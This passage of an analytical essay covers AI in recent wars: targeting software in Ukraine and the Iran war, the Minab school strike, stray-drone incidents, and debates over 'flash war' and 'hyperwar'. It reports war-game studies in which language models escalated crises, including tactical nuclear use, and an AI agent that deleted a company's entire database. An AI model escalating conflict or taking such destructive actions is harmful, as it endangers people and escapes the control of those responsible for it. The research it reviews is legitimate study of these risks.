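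An army can set rules that protect time for checking an AI's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think through a decision before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an earlier study about planning healthy meals, but nobody knows how well they would work in a targeting cell. They would also remove some of the speed that the army bought the software to gain. Jensen and Strohmeyer face the same trade-off in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, because they want small, AI-assisted staffs that decide in minutes instead of days but also want people to verify what the AI recommends.

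Militaries could also use the time saved to protect civilians. Nadibaidze and colleagues list uses such as warning people to leave a danger zone, estimating damage to a power plant and planning mine clearance. Ukraine plans mine clearance with software from the American company Palantir.

### Delta and Hedgehog 2025

Ukraine's Defence Ministry developed Delta with NATO partners and formally adopted it in February 2023. According to Kasapoglu, Delta shows commanders a shared map, distinguishes friendly from enemy forces, keeps Ukrainian drones out of each other's way, carries secure messages and uses AI to analyse live video.

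Other Ukrainian programs do narrower jobs. With Kropyva, a scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the app sends them to the nearest artillery battery. Reportedly, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. Griselda gathers intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases. Fedorov said in 2023 that a report reached its user within 28 seconds of entering the system.

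Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it is often unclear whether such programs contain AI or only conventional software. Much of their speed comes from getting information to the right person quickly, which doesn't require a machine to judge what is a target. An app that delivers coordinates in seconds shortens the kill chain, but the gunner's commander still has to make the same decision.

Kasapoglu writes that the ten or so Ukrainians at the Hedgehog 2025 exercise used Delta to combine intelligence, identify targets and coordinate their strikes. Troops from 12 NATO countries took part, and the Ukrainians faced a mechanised force of several thousand that included parts of a British brigade and an Estonian division.

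The ten people notionally destroyed 17 vehicles and carried out 30 further strikes in half a day. If that means 12 hours, they averaged one attack about every 15 minutes, which is quick for a group that size but leaves time for someone to look at each target and decide whether to strike.

### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video that it had too few people to watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System now puts many sources of data on one map. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.

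Maven's image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and order the attack from the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that was backed by more than 2,000 staff.

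The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to strike.

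The pace of the first day did not last. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reported Central Command's count for the first two days, which suggests only about 250 targets were struck on the second. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, or about 340 a day over 38 days.

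Maven's contribution to this is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that the military used Maven for strike missions "across the entire battle space". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said that it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Use of the system on classified networks rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. But the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense no specific examples, and both it and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor.

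CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Both could be right if the tenfold figure refers to how many targets a staff can prepare and Cooper's to the size of the attack. Maven may therefore have reduced the number of people needed for a big air campaign more than it increased the number of strikes.

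The Iranian total is also weak evidence of how quickly people approved targets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets, which forces engaged in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day. Planners could have prepared many of the other 9,000 well in advance, some of them before the war.

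The difference between the 340 American strikes a day in Iran and the 429 a day that Israel reported in Gaza does not show that the Israeli system was faster. The American figure excludes Israel's own strikes on Iran. The targets also differed. Many in Iran were military sites, such as missile stores and air defences, spread over a country more than 4,000 times the size of Gaza, while many in Gaza were homes and other buildings in crowded neighbourhoods. The two militaries may also count differently, since one "target" can be a single house or a base that takes several bombs. Both figures are counts of strikes, not of the recommendations that people reviewed or rejected.

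Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reported.

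The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed. Air Force Times reported that by 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone who looked could have learned it was a school.

In March a preliminary US military investigation found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that this showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October.

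AI's role is disputed. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the error was a common human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, a Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in the review, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its title overstates the findings, since AI was only one of several causes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

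These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because its data still showed a military building there, and a person could then have approved the strike without checking. Analysts working by hand from the same old record could have made the same mistake. The software would matter most if officers assumed it had already done a check and so skipped their own.

The most specific evidence on checking comes from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to the article, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. If that is right, officials overrode a warning that the software displayed, rather than trusting the software too much on this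 point.

It would still be a case of speed displacing judgement, but nothing about the target required speed, because a building cannot move and the United States chose when to begin the war. Staff could have checked the site in the weeks before the attack, or commanders could have left it off the first day's list until someone had checked it. To establish how far Maven contributed, investigators would need to publish what it recommended, which warnings the approving officers saw and how long they spent on the decision.

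## Flash war after Ukraine and Gaza

No public record from Ukraine or Gaza shows automated systems on opposing sides escalating the fighting without a human choice, even though armies have flown more drones in Ukraine than in any earlier war. The last two premises of flash war are that machines will react to each other too fast for anyone to stop them and that the fighting will escalate without anyone choosing it. Neither has a confirmed example yet.

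The war in Gaza could hardly have provided an example of a flash war, because Israel's opponents there had few machines that could respond to Israel's. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets, reacts within seconds, but, as with the Phalanx gun, the exchange ends when the interceptor hits or misses.

Both sides in Ukraine use drones, but people fly most of them. The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its own target, but it was attacking a petrol station, and no automated Ukrainian weapon responded. A brief exchange of fire between automated weapons could have gone unreported, since armies seldom publish their logs and an outsider might mistake it for an ordinary engagement. An escalation big enough to change the course of the war would be much harder to miss.

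The nearest precedent from the conflict is NotPetya, a Russian computer worm aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and caused $10 billion in damage, according to *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an article by Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where he works. Nobody chose most of the victims, but NotPetya was one side's program copying itself rather than reacting to an enemy program, and no government went to war over it.

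The escalation that did occur came from decisions by leaders and commanders. Russia massed troops for months before invading in 2022, and the United States watched the build-up and warned its allies. Ukraine planned its 2024 attack on Kursk in secret. In June 2026 it launched one of its largest drone attacks of the war, which hit oil refineries in Moscow and, by Kasapoglu's account, disrupted hundreds of civilian flights. The fastest of these decisions came within hours of the Hamas attack, when Israeli officers ordered looser rules on civilian harm. Israel began its main ground invasion about three weeks later.

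### Russian drones over Poland

Stray drones come closer to the predicted flash war, because a machine can cross a border without anyone intending it to. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that radar detected 21 drones in Polish airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. They were probably Gerberas, cheap Russian drones that can carry explosives or act as decoys. A Gerbera usually follows a route its crew loads before launch, so probably only the navigation was automated.

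Poland had time to prepare. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the Polish army saw the first signs of the attack on Ukraine at 22:06, according to LaPresse's *Poland, Tusk* (2025). The first drone crossed the border about 84 minutes later, at about 23:30, and the last at about 6:30 in the morning. Ukraine sent warnings through the night as it tracked drones heading west.

When Russian drones entered Polish airspace, the operational commander of Poland's armed forces chose which ones to attack based on whether they could pose a threat, according to the military statement in MILMAG's *Polish military engaged Russian drones over Poland* (2025). Polish and Dutch aircraft then shot down at least three. TWZ's *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* (2025) reports that it was the first time NATO planes had engaged potential threats in allied airspace. Patriot batteries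 in the region detected the drones on radar but did not fire, although the Patriot's automatic mode made it the weapon best suited to a machine-speed response.

Poland and Russia disagreed about whether the incursion was deliberate. Poland's foreign minister said in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace* (2025) that Polish and NATO air forces believed the drones had been deliberately aimed. Russia denied aiming at Poland, and the head of the Belarusian general staff blamed jamming. Tusk had attributed some earlier drone incursions from Ukraine to errors or disorientation, but many of the drones in this incursion came from Belarus, according to the Polish government's *Poland moves to invoke NATO Article 4 after airspace violation*.

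Poland described the incursion as an ordered provocation, while Belarus described it as an accident involving drones and jammers. Poland could not be sure which it was that night, but it had hours in which to limit its response to the drones themselves. Tusk said that a large conflict was closer than at any time since the Second World War, but that there was no reason to say Poland was at war.

NATO's members met the same day under Article 4 of their treaty, which says members will consult when one of them feels threatened. Two days later they announced Eastern Sentry, a reinforcement of air defences on the alliance's eastern side, according to NATO (2025). The drones led to a military build-up, but governments discussed and agreed on it.

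### Ukrainian drones in Latvia

On 7 May 2026, three Ukrainian drones bound for Russian ports on the Baltic Sea entered Latvia instead, according to European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026), which reports that two struck an empty oil depot in Rēzekne. Ada Derana's *Latvian PM resigns after row over stray Ukrainian drones* (2026) says that one hit the depot, another crashed and the third flew back out of Latvia. Nobody was hurt.

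Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the Ukrainian drones, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Latvian prime minister resigns after controversy over stray Ukrainian drones* (2026). Russian equipment probably disrupted the drones' navigation signals, and their autopilots kept flying them in the wrong direction. This is the best example from either war of opposing systems interacting to produce an attack that the weapon's owner did not want.

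The incident does not satisfy the third premise because the drones' change of course did not set off another machine. It is also a weaker example of an attack that no one chose if Ukraine was right about Russia's intentions, because someone would then have chosen to send the drones off course, though perhaps without knowing where they would land.

Latvia reacted too slowly. A drone crossed the border undetected, and residents received emergency alerts about an hour after the impact, according to bne IntelliNews' *Latvian defence minister resigns after drone crash*. Dawn's *Latvian PM resigns over straying Ukraine drones* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said Latvia had not deployed its anti-drone systems quickly enough. The defence minister was out of office by 10 May. His party then withdrew its support, and Siliņa resigned on 14 May.

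A malfunction helped bring down a government within a week, although the coalition had been under strain for months. Politicians decided every step after the crash, and none of those steps was military retaliation. Ukraine apologised and offered to help.

A month later, on 8 June, a French fighter shot down a drone over eastern Latvia, the first time a NATO jet had done so there, according to Hubenko (2026), in *Latvia*. NATO had become more willing to shoot, but people still took time to check the risks first. The Insider reported the defence minister as saying that the decision to fire came after officials had confirmed that it would not endanger people or civilian buildings.

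Neither incident killed anyone, which made restraint easier. A stray drone that hit a crowded block of flats would put leaders under much more pressure to retaliate, even if they had just as long to think.

### How Scharre's warning changed

Two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Scharre wrote in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) that jamming and attacks on drone operators made autonomous drones valuable. He predicted that military competition would probably end in "war executed at machine speed and beyond human control".

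The second claim does not follow from the first, because jamming does not require a drone to act faster. The second claim rests on Scharre's older argument about competition for speed. He wrote that faster software gives people more time to think in theory, but that in practice each side would use the time to act sooner, until people did little more than switch the machines on. The war in Ukraine provided good evidence for the point about jamming, but the rest was still a forecast.

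The same article describes how one encounter might escalate. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, and in March 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. People controlled both drones remotely, so people decided how to respond. A future drone programmed to fire back would do so at once. Scharre proposed an agreement on how autonomous craft should behave near each other, modelled on a 1972 agreement that reduced incidents between the American and Soviet navies.

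Scharre discussed flash war again in an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk. They recorded it in October 2025, and it came out that December. He still asked whether "something like a flash war" could happen, and still saw no way to call a halt in wartime. But he pointed out that people flew most of Ukraine's drones remotely and that the drones did not work together. He said that 10,000 drones each looking for a target are very different from 10,000 that cooperate.

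He expected isolated use of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, and small swarms perhaps in 15 to 20. Something like hyperwar might take 30 or 40 years. He thought the main obstacle was how slowly armed forces learn to use new technology. But on computer networks, he thought attackers and defenders would have to hand control to machines much sooner.

This timetable is one expert's guess, and part of it already looks too slow. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, the first stage arrived within a year of the recording. Scharre also told Rodriguez that AI progress kept surprising him and things he might have expected by 2040 were already happening. AI progress alone would not remove the obstacle he considered largest, but it makes a date 40 years away hard to rely on.

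Scharre also estimated how long a very fast physical war would take. Missiles might need 20 minutes to reach their targets, and a full exchange of salvos might last several hours, perhaps ten. A ground invasion would still take days. The incursion into Poland lasted about seven hours, and the commander was able to decide case by case. Ten hours of thousands of missiles and drones would be far harder to control, but leaders would have some time to call each other. They would have no time to do so in a conflict that was over in milliseconds, as a stock market crash can be.

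He also thought a collision between drones in the South China Sea would not by itself lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse, though some might feel they had to respond to look strong. He said there are no real examples of accidental wars in history, though there are plenty of miscalculations. His view is much weaker than the claim that machines could start a war on their own.

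In 2026 Scharre turned to other dangers. In a March article for CNAS, he still asked how people would keep control of war at machine speed, a change he expected to take decades. But much of the article was about general-purpose AI, such as language models that produce false information, flatter their users or select information that confirms what an analyst already believes. In April, he wrote in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) that the next step was "agentic warfare", in which AI systems take actions as well as give advice. He expected armed forces to adopt such agents within a few years, for tasks from maintenance to cyberattacks.

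By June, in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he was mainly concerned that the United States was losing its technological lead. He wrote that cheap drones had let Iran damage a much stronger opponent, and that rival armed forces would soon have AI models as good as America's. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, with guardrails and better training. He also warned about an AI agent that had deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

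Scharre still argues that competition for speed erodes human control, and he has never withdrawn his warning about flash war. But he no longer presents international limits on autonomous weapons as the most urgent task. In his recent articles, he writes less about two sides' machines provoking each other and more about failures inside one side's own systems. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files too fast for anyone to stop it, even when no enemy machine has provoked it.

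### AI advice in a crisis

In the newer version of the worry, people still give the orders, but the speed of the software limits how long they have to decide. Software analyses the intelligence, warns that an attack is likely and proposes a response within minutes. The leader cannot check the analysis in that time and assumes that the other side has similar software and may be about to act, so waiting seems more dangerous than striking first.

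This would not count as a flash war under the fourth premise, because someone chose to escalate. It is closer to the story by Price and colleagues, in which leaders authorise a nuclear exchange and nobody can later say what caused it.

Nuclear warning is the clearest case, because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles that an incoming strike could destroy. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI could help by spotting mobile launchers or by getting reliable information to leaders sooner, which would give them more time to decide. He opposed using AI to estimate the chance that an attack was under way. There is no data on surprise nuclear attacks to train such a system on, and nobody could test it under real conditions. If it reported a 70 per cent chance of attack, its explanation might not match how it had reached that number.

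The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with VRYAN, a computer system that collected supposed signs of an American attack, such as stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior officials. KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they sent in bad ones, which a faster computer would only have processed sooner.

Even an accurate system can mislead when real attacks are very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that in a crisis the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 days it would give about ten false alarms and one true one, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be right. A leader who had heard that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks could easily believe that an alarm was probably right.

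Scharre suggested reversing the task, so that the software would list possible reasons an alarm was false, such as that someone had loaded a training tape or another country had launched a research rocket. This would give officers specific things to check and bias them towards waiting. But it could also lead them to dismiss a real warning.

The United States and China have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Scharre wants other nuclear powers to join them. Such a promise rules out an automatic launch, but it does not ensure that the person deciding has enough time or independent information to disagree with the software.

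### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published in 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they would escalate. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, which ranged from sending messages to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in simulations that began with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

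All five models escalated to some degree, including from the calm start, and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. An armed force would be unlikely to use that version. All the models are long out of date.

*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper by Lamparth and colleagues, added a human comparison. They ran a game about a US-China crisis with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate the teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. When the models simulated team discussions, the imaginary experts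 agreed with each other far too readily.

Newer models did not play more peacefully. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In 20 of them, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in or withdrew.

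Payne's most relevant result for a crisis is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a fixed end. If that holds more widely, a model that seems cautious in ordinary testing could give very different advice when time is short.

The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's games began in a nuclear crisis and offered nuclear weapons as moves, and their use killed no one. The sample was also small, with 21 games between three models. The models may have been imitating the thrillers and strategy books in their training data, where crises tend to escalate.

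In all three studies the models made the decisions themselves, so none tested the situation that worries Scharre. An AI adviser's effect depends on whether the leader listens to it. To measure that effect, researchers would need to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without AI advice, vary the deadline, and compare how fast and how far they escalate. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people defer most when they cannot check the advice, as would often happen in a crisis. But those experiments tested decisions about single targets, while a president has advisers, allies and perhaps a telephone line to the enemy.

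### How much the absence of a flash war counts

The lack of a flash war in Ukraine or Gaza is only weak evidence against the idea, because neither war met the conditions for one. At most one side in Gaza had weapons that could be part of a chain of automatic reactions, and in Ukraine such weapons were still experimental in late 2026.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the absence of a flash war in Ukraine and Gaza should change anyone's mind. Suppose a person thinks the theory of flash war is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, a long war between two heavily automated armies has a 50 per cent chance of producing a flash war, while a war with little autonomy has a 1 per cent chance. If it is wrong, the chance is zero in both cases. When no flash war occurs, the person's confidence in the theory should fall from 50 to 33 per cent after the heavily automated war,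 but only to 49.7 per cent after the war with little autonomy.

A sceptic can reply that the lack of autonomy is itself evidence against the second premise, that competition for faster reactions soon pushes people out of the loop. Two armies fought for more than four years with every reason to seek an advantage, and neither handed most of its attacks over to machines. This is weaker evidence about what would happen if people did leave the loop. The armies also kept pilots partly because the software was not good enough, and that limit may ease as software improves.

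The incidents in Poland and Latvia are better evidence on the fourth premise, because machines did cross borders and there were doubts about who had intended it. Governments kept the military response small both times, which supports Scharre's view that an accident seldom leads to war unless leaders want one. But there were only two incidents, neither caused deaths, and all the countries involved had strong reasons to avoid a war between Russia and NATO.

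A proper test of the flash war idea would need opposing machines that respond to each other. Scharre's example is the sea and air around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where American and Chinese drones might one day patrol close together. Each would have to assess whether the other was about to attack. Because the two countries would still be at peace, a single automatic shot could have far greater consequences than it would in a war already under way.

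## Hyperwar after Ukraine: redefined and rejected

The war in Ukraine is not a hyperwar by Allen and Husain's 2017 definition, because people still choose most of the targets and fly most of the drones. Some writers call it one anyway, and Husain later wrote that armed forces already accept hyperwar as a fact, but both use the word more loosely. Critics concluded from Ukraine that speed had never mattered as much as its advocates believed.

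### How the definition loosened

Husain was unclear from the start about whether hyperwar was still in the future. In 2017 he told Fifth Domain that it "is here", but in the same interview he said people might keep pulling the trigger for the foreseeable future.

In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion, Allen offered a much broader definition at a Pentagon speaker session. He described hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advanced and advancing technologies, according to a summary from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), part of the US National Defense University. The railway and the telegraph also accelerated conflict when they were new, so it is hard to think of a modern war this definition excludes.

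Husain went further after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to build thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In *Hyperwar Ascendant*, an essay reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he wrote that armed forces around the world seemed to accept hyperwar "as a de facto reality". His main examples were Replicator and China's progress in automated manufacturing and missiles. Those are plans and purchases, so they are weak evidence of how anyone was fighting. David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan report in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, that Replicator promised thousands of systems by mid-2025 and delivered only hundreds.

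In a Hudson Institute report subtitled *The Rise of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar*, Kasapoglu traces the word "hyperwar" to the 2017 article but defines it as a combination of AI, autonomous systems, sensors and software that compresses the OODA loop to machine speed. This definition drops the condition that people make almost none of the decisions. In Kasapoglu's account, people stay inside the kill chain for some missions, and in others they supervise, authorise or step in only at critical points. Kasapoglu accepts that the drone war does not yet involve fully autonomous combat. He expects the use of cheap, replaceable mass under human command to last, though in 2017 this would have sounded like the kind of war that hyperwar was going to replace.

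| Year | What makes a war a hyperwar | Does Ukraine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | People make almost none of the decisions | No |
| 2018 | AI speeds up analysis and decisions, with or without autonomous weapons | Largely |
| 2021 | Advancing technology speeds up conflict | Yes, like most modern wars |
| 2026 | AI, sensors and software compress the OODA loop to machine speed | It depends what "machine speed" means |

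Kasapoglu uses "machine speed" for several things. Sometimes he means kill-chain time, and sometimes how fast engineers change their drones, which takes weeks. Elsewhere he describes fighting at a tempo beyond the traditional human rhythm of planning and striking. That compares armies with how they used to work, and an army can fight faster than it did before without going faster than people can think.

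The 2026 definition still comes with a prediction. Kasapoglu writes that hyperwar favours the side that can process information, command its forces and strike with greater speed and scale. But the words "and scale" make this hard to disprove, because a slower army that won by having more drones would also fit. To test the claim, someone could measure both sides' kill-chain times before a series of battles, then check whether the faster side did better when numbers were about equal. Without a separate measure of speed, analysts may assume that the winner was faster because it won.

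*Artificial Intelligence, Hyperwar, and the Contest for Human Autonomy* (2025), from the Indian military think tank CLAWS, stretches the word "hyperwar" further, applying it to a contest over what people perceive and how they think. In the paper, "autonomy" includes people's freedom to make up their own minds. That contest may be a serious problem, but evidence from the front in Ukraine can't show whether the paper's argument is right.

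### Ukraine as the start of automated war

Eric Schmidt, whose company makes the Bumblebee drones flown by Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, visited Ukraine regularly with a co-author from September 2022. At first they saw an old-fashioned war of tanks, artillery and trenches. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025) they describe how small piloted drones transformed the war from 2023, until fighting between drones became a central part of it. They conclude that drones have largely replaced older weapons, including tanks, artillery and aircraft.

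Schmidt has a financial interest in that conclusion, since the article discloses that he is a longtime investor in defence technology and has money in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. That is a reason to compare his claims with those of people who have less to gain. Kasapoglu is enthusiastic about drones but judges that they cannot fully replace artillery, armour, air power or long-range fire, and he warns NATO against buying them at the expense of rebuilding its conventional firepower.

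The article's evidence also doesn't match its title. Schmidt and his co-author write that a unit's strength now depends on how many skilled drone operators it has, which describes a drone war but hardly an automated one. Husain had predicted the reverse in 2017, when he told Fifth Domain that the advantage of well-trained people would shrink because software "pilots" need no training and never tire. Terminal guidance has begun to narrow the gap between good and average pilots but hasn't closed it.

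Petraeus and Flanagan stay closer to the original idea. They write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose", and they expect groups of drones and ground robots, as large as a battalion, to coordinate among themselves. They call the next step "autonomy from launch", meaning that a machine would adapt its mission, work with other machines and choose among permitted actions from the moment it set off. Commanders could still call it back as long as communications lasted.

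In this scheme, people make most of their decisions before the battle. A commander sets the area, the time limit, the permitted targets and the conditions for breaking off. Machines might be allowed to attack armoured vehicles in a certain corridor, for example, but need a person's confirmation for anything within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The commander would approve a kind of attack instead of each attack. Petraeus and Flanagan's forecast will be wrong if armies that approve strikes individually continue to fight effectively against armies that don't.

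Their evidence from Ukraine is mostly about jamming. Jamming explains why a drone may need to finish its mission alone, but it doesn't show that people are too slow to approve attacks. By their own account, thousands of drones can find and strike a target without continuous control, while people fly millions remotely.

Petraeus and Flanagan also accept the main warning about flash war. They propose setting limits beforehand and keeping decisions about escalation with people, but an army can do this only for its own machines, which is also the weakness of circuit breakers on the battlefield.

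### Industrial output against speed

The belief that the faster side wins is much older than hyperwar. David Betz and M.L.R. Smith attack it in *Smart Weapons, Dumb Assumptions* (2025), an essay for Military Strategy Magazine. They criticise "shock and awe", an American doctrine from 1996 for paralysing an enemy's will with sudden overwhelming force, and the later hope that sensors, networks and precise weapons would make wars short. They do not mention hyperwar, which adds AI to the same hope.

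They argue that speed cannot replace strategy. The United States and its allies began their wars in Iraq and Afghanistan quickly but could not end them. Precise weapons hit their targets, but they do not remove a dug-in enemy who adapts and is still shooting after the strike. In their view, the outcome of a long war depends on how much each side can produce and how much punishment it can take.

Much of their case is about production. They wrote that Russia was making about three times as many artillery shells as all Western countries together, and more armoured vehicles, drones and missiles than all of NATO. They put American output of the SM-3, a ship-launched missile that intercepts ballistic missiles, at 12 a year.

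Production can limit even a very fast weapon such as the SM-3. If a fleet had 100 of them and fired two at each incoming missile, it would have none left after the fiftieth. Faster computers might help it intercept more of those 50, but not any that followed. At 12 a year, the factory would need more than eight years to replace what the fleet might have fired in an afternoon.

Betz and Smith are less convincing when they predict who will win. In June 2025 they wrote that Russia's industrial model looked like the winning one, and that Ukraine had already lost strategically because it was hard to imagine it recovering all its territory. Ukraine has not recovered it, but Russia's lead in shells has not brought victory either, and even by Russia's own count its gains in 2026 came to about 1 per cent of Ukraine. Wells and Kryzhanivska (2026) report Ukraine's claim that in March 2026 it took back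 more land than Russia gained, for the first time in three years. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that by July, Ukrainian strikes on refineries and transport a hundred kilometres or more behind the front had forced Russia to begin overhauling its air defences.

Betz and Smith could reply that factories make drones too. Horowitz makes a similar point in *Autonomous Ukraine*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, where he describes Ukraine as the start of an "era of mass in warfare". That reply would preserve Betz and Smith's argument about industry, but if shells, drones and foreign supplies all count as industrial capacity, almost any outcome can confirm that industrial capacity wins wars. They can better defend the narrower claim that faster strikes alone did not quickly decide a war between two large, determined armies.

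Allen and Husain also predicted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (2018) that population would matter less because autonomous machines would take over much of the work of soldiers. They expected small, rich countries such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to become much more powerful as a result.

The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Drones let a small number of soldiers hold a long front, and the government planned to supply 50,000 ground robots in 2026, partly to move supplies and evacuate the wounded. But Ukraine was still short of soldiers. Kasapoglu writes that a contract meant to attract volunteers aged 18 to 24 did not bring in enough recruits, and that weaker brigades kept losing soldiers to better ones. The Emirates are also an awkward example, because cheap drones helped a larger and poorer country hurt a small rich one. On 1 March 2026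 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and disrupted financial systems and other services.

### Why better sensors can lengthen a war

In *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, the retired US Army officer Amos Fox argues that seeing more and striking faster tends to make wars longer rather than shorter. AI helps each side find anything that moves, so soldiers hide in trenches, bunkers and cities, where air attacks are less effective. The armies then have to fight for fixed positions, which uses up more soldiers and ammunition, and more civilians die because much of the fighting is in towns.

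Fox thinks that enthusiasts have generalised too much from unusual battles. In the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed Armenian forces that had poor air defences and poor tactics, yet many commentators announced a revolution. In early 2022 Ukrainian drones had similar success against Russian columns using only a few roads. Fox argues that long-range strikes work well against dense formations on predictable routes, but much less well once the enemy spreads out. By the summer of 2022 the front had largely settled, and jamming and air defences had sidelined the large drones that had done well at the start.

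He also describes the promise of speed as an old idea with new names. In a 2001 document, the US Army already told soldiers to see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively.

The later fighting in Ukraine supports most of Fox's sequence, but his confidence in shelter looks less justified. Drones cause heavy Russian casualties even though the soldiers are scattered and do all they can to hide. Trenches and cellars may prevent a quick defeat but not heavy losses.

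Fox still sees a use for military AI. His proposal, "obstructive warfare", would use mobile autonomous systems to attack an enemy's data, slow its decisions and destroy its forces before they reach friendly troops. For instance, an army could flood the enemy's sensors with false signals, so that enemy staff spent hours working out what was real. This has more in common with hyperwar than his criticism suggests. In Boyd's OODA loop, an army needs to be faster than its enemy, and it can achieve that by slowing the enemy down.

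### War's nature and the habit of extrapolation

Military theorists often separate the character of war, meaning its weapons and methods, from its nature. They take its nature to be permanent and define it as a violent contest between human wills under uncertainty. According to INSS, Allen suggested at the 2021 session that autonomous systems might blur this distinction.

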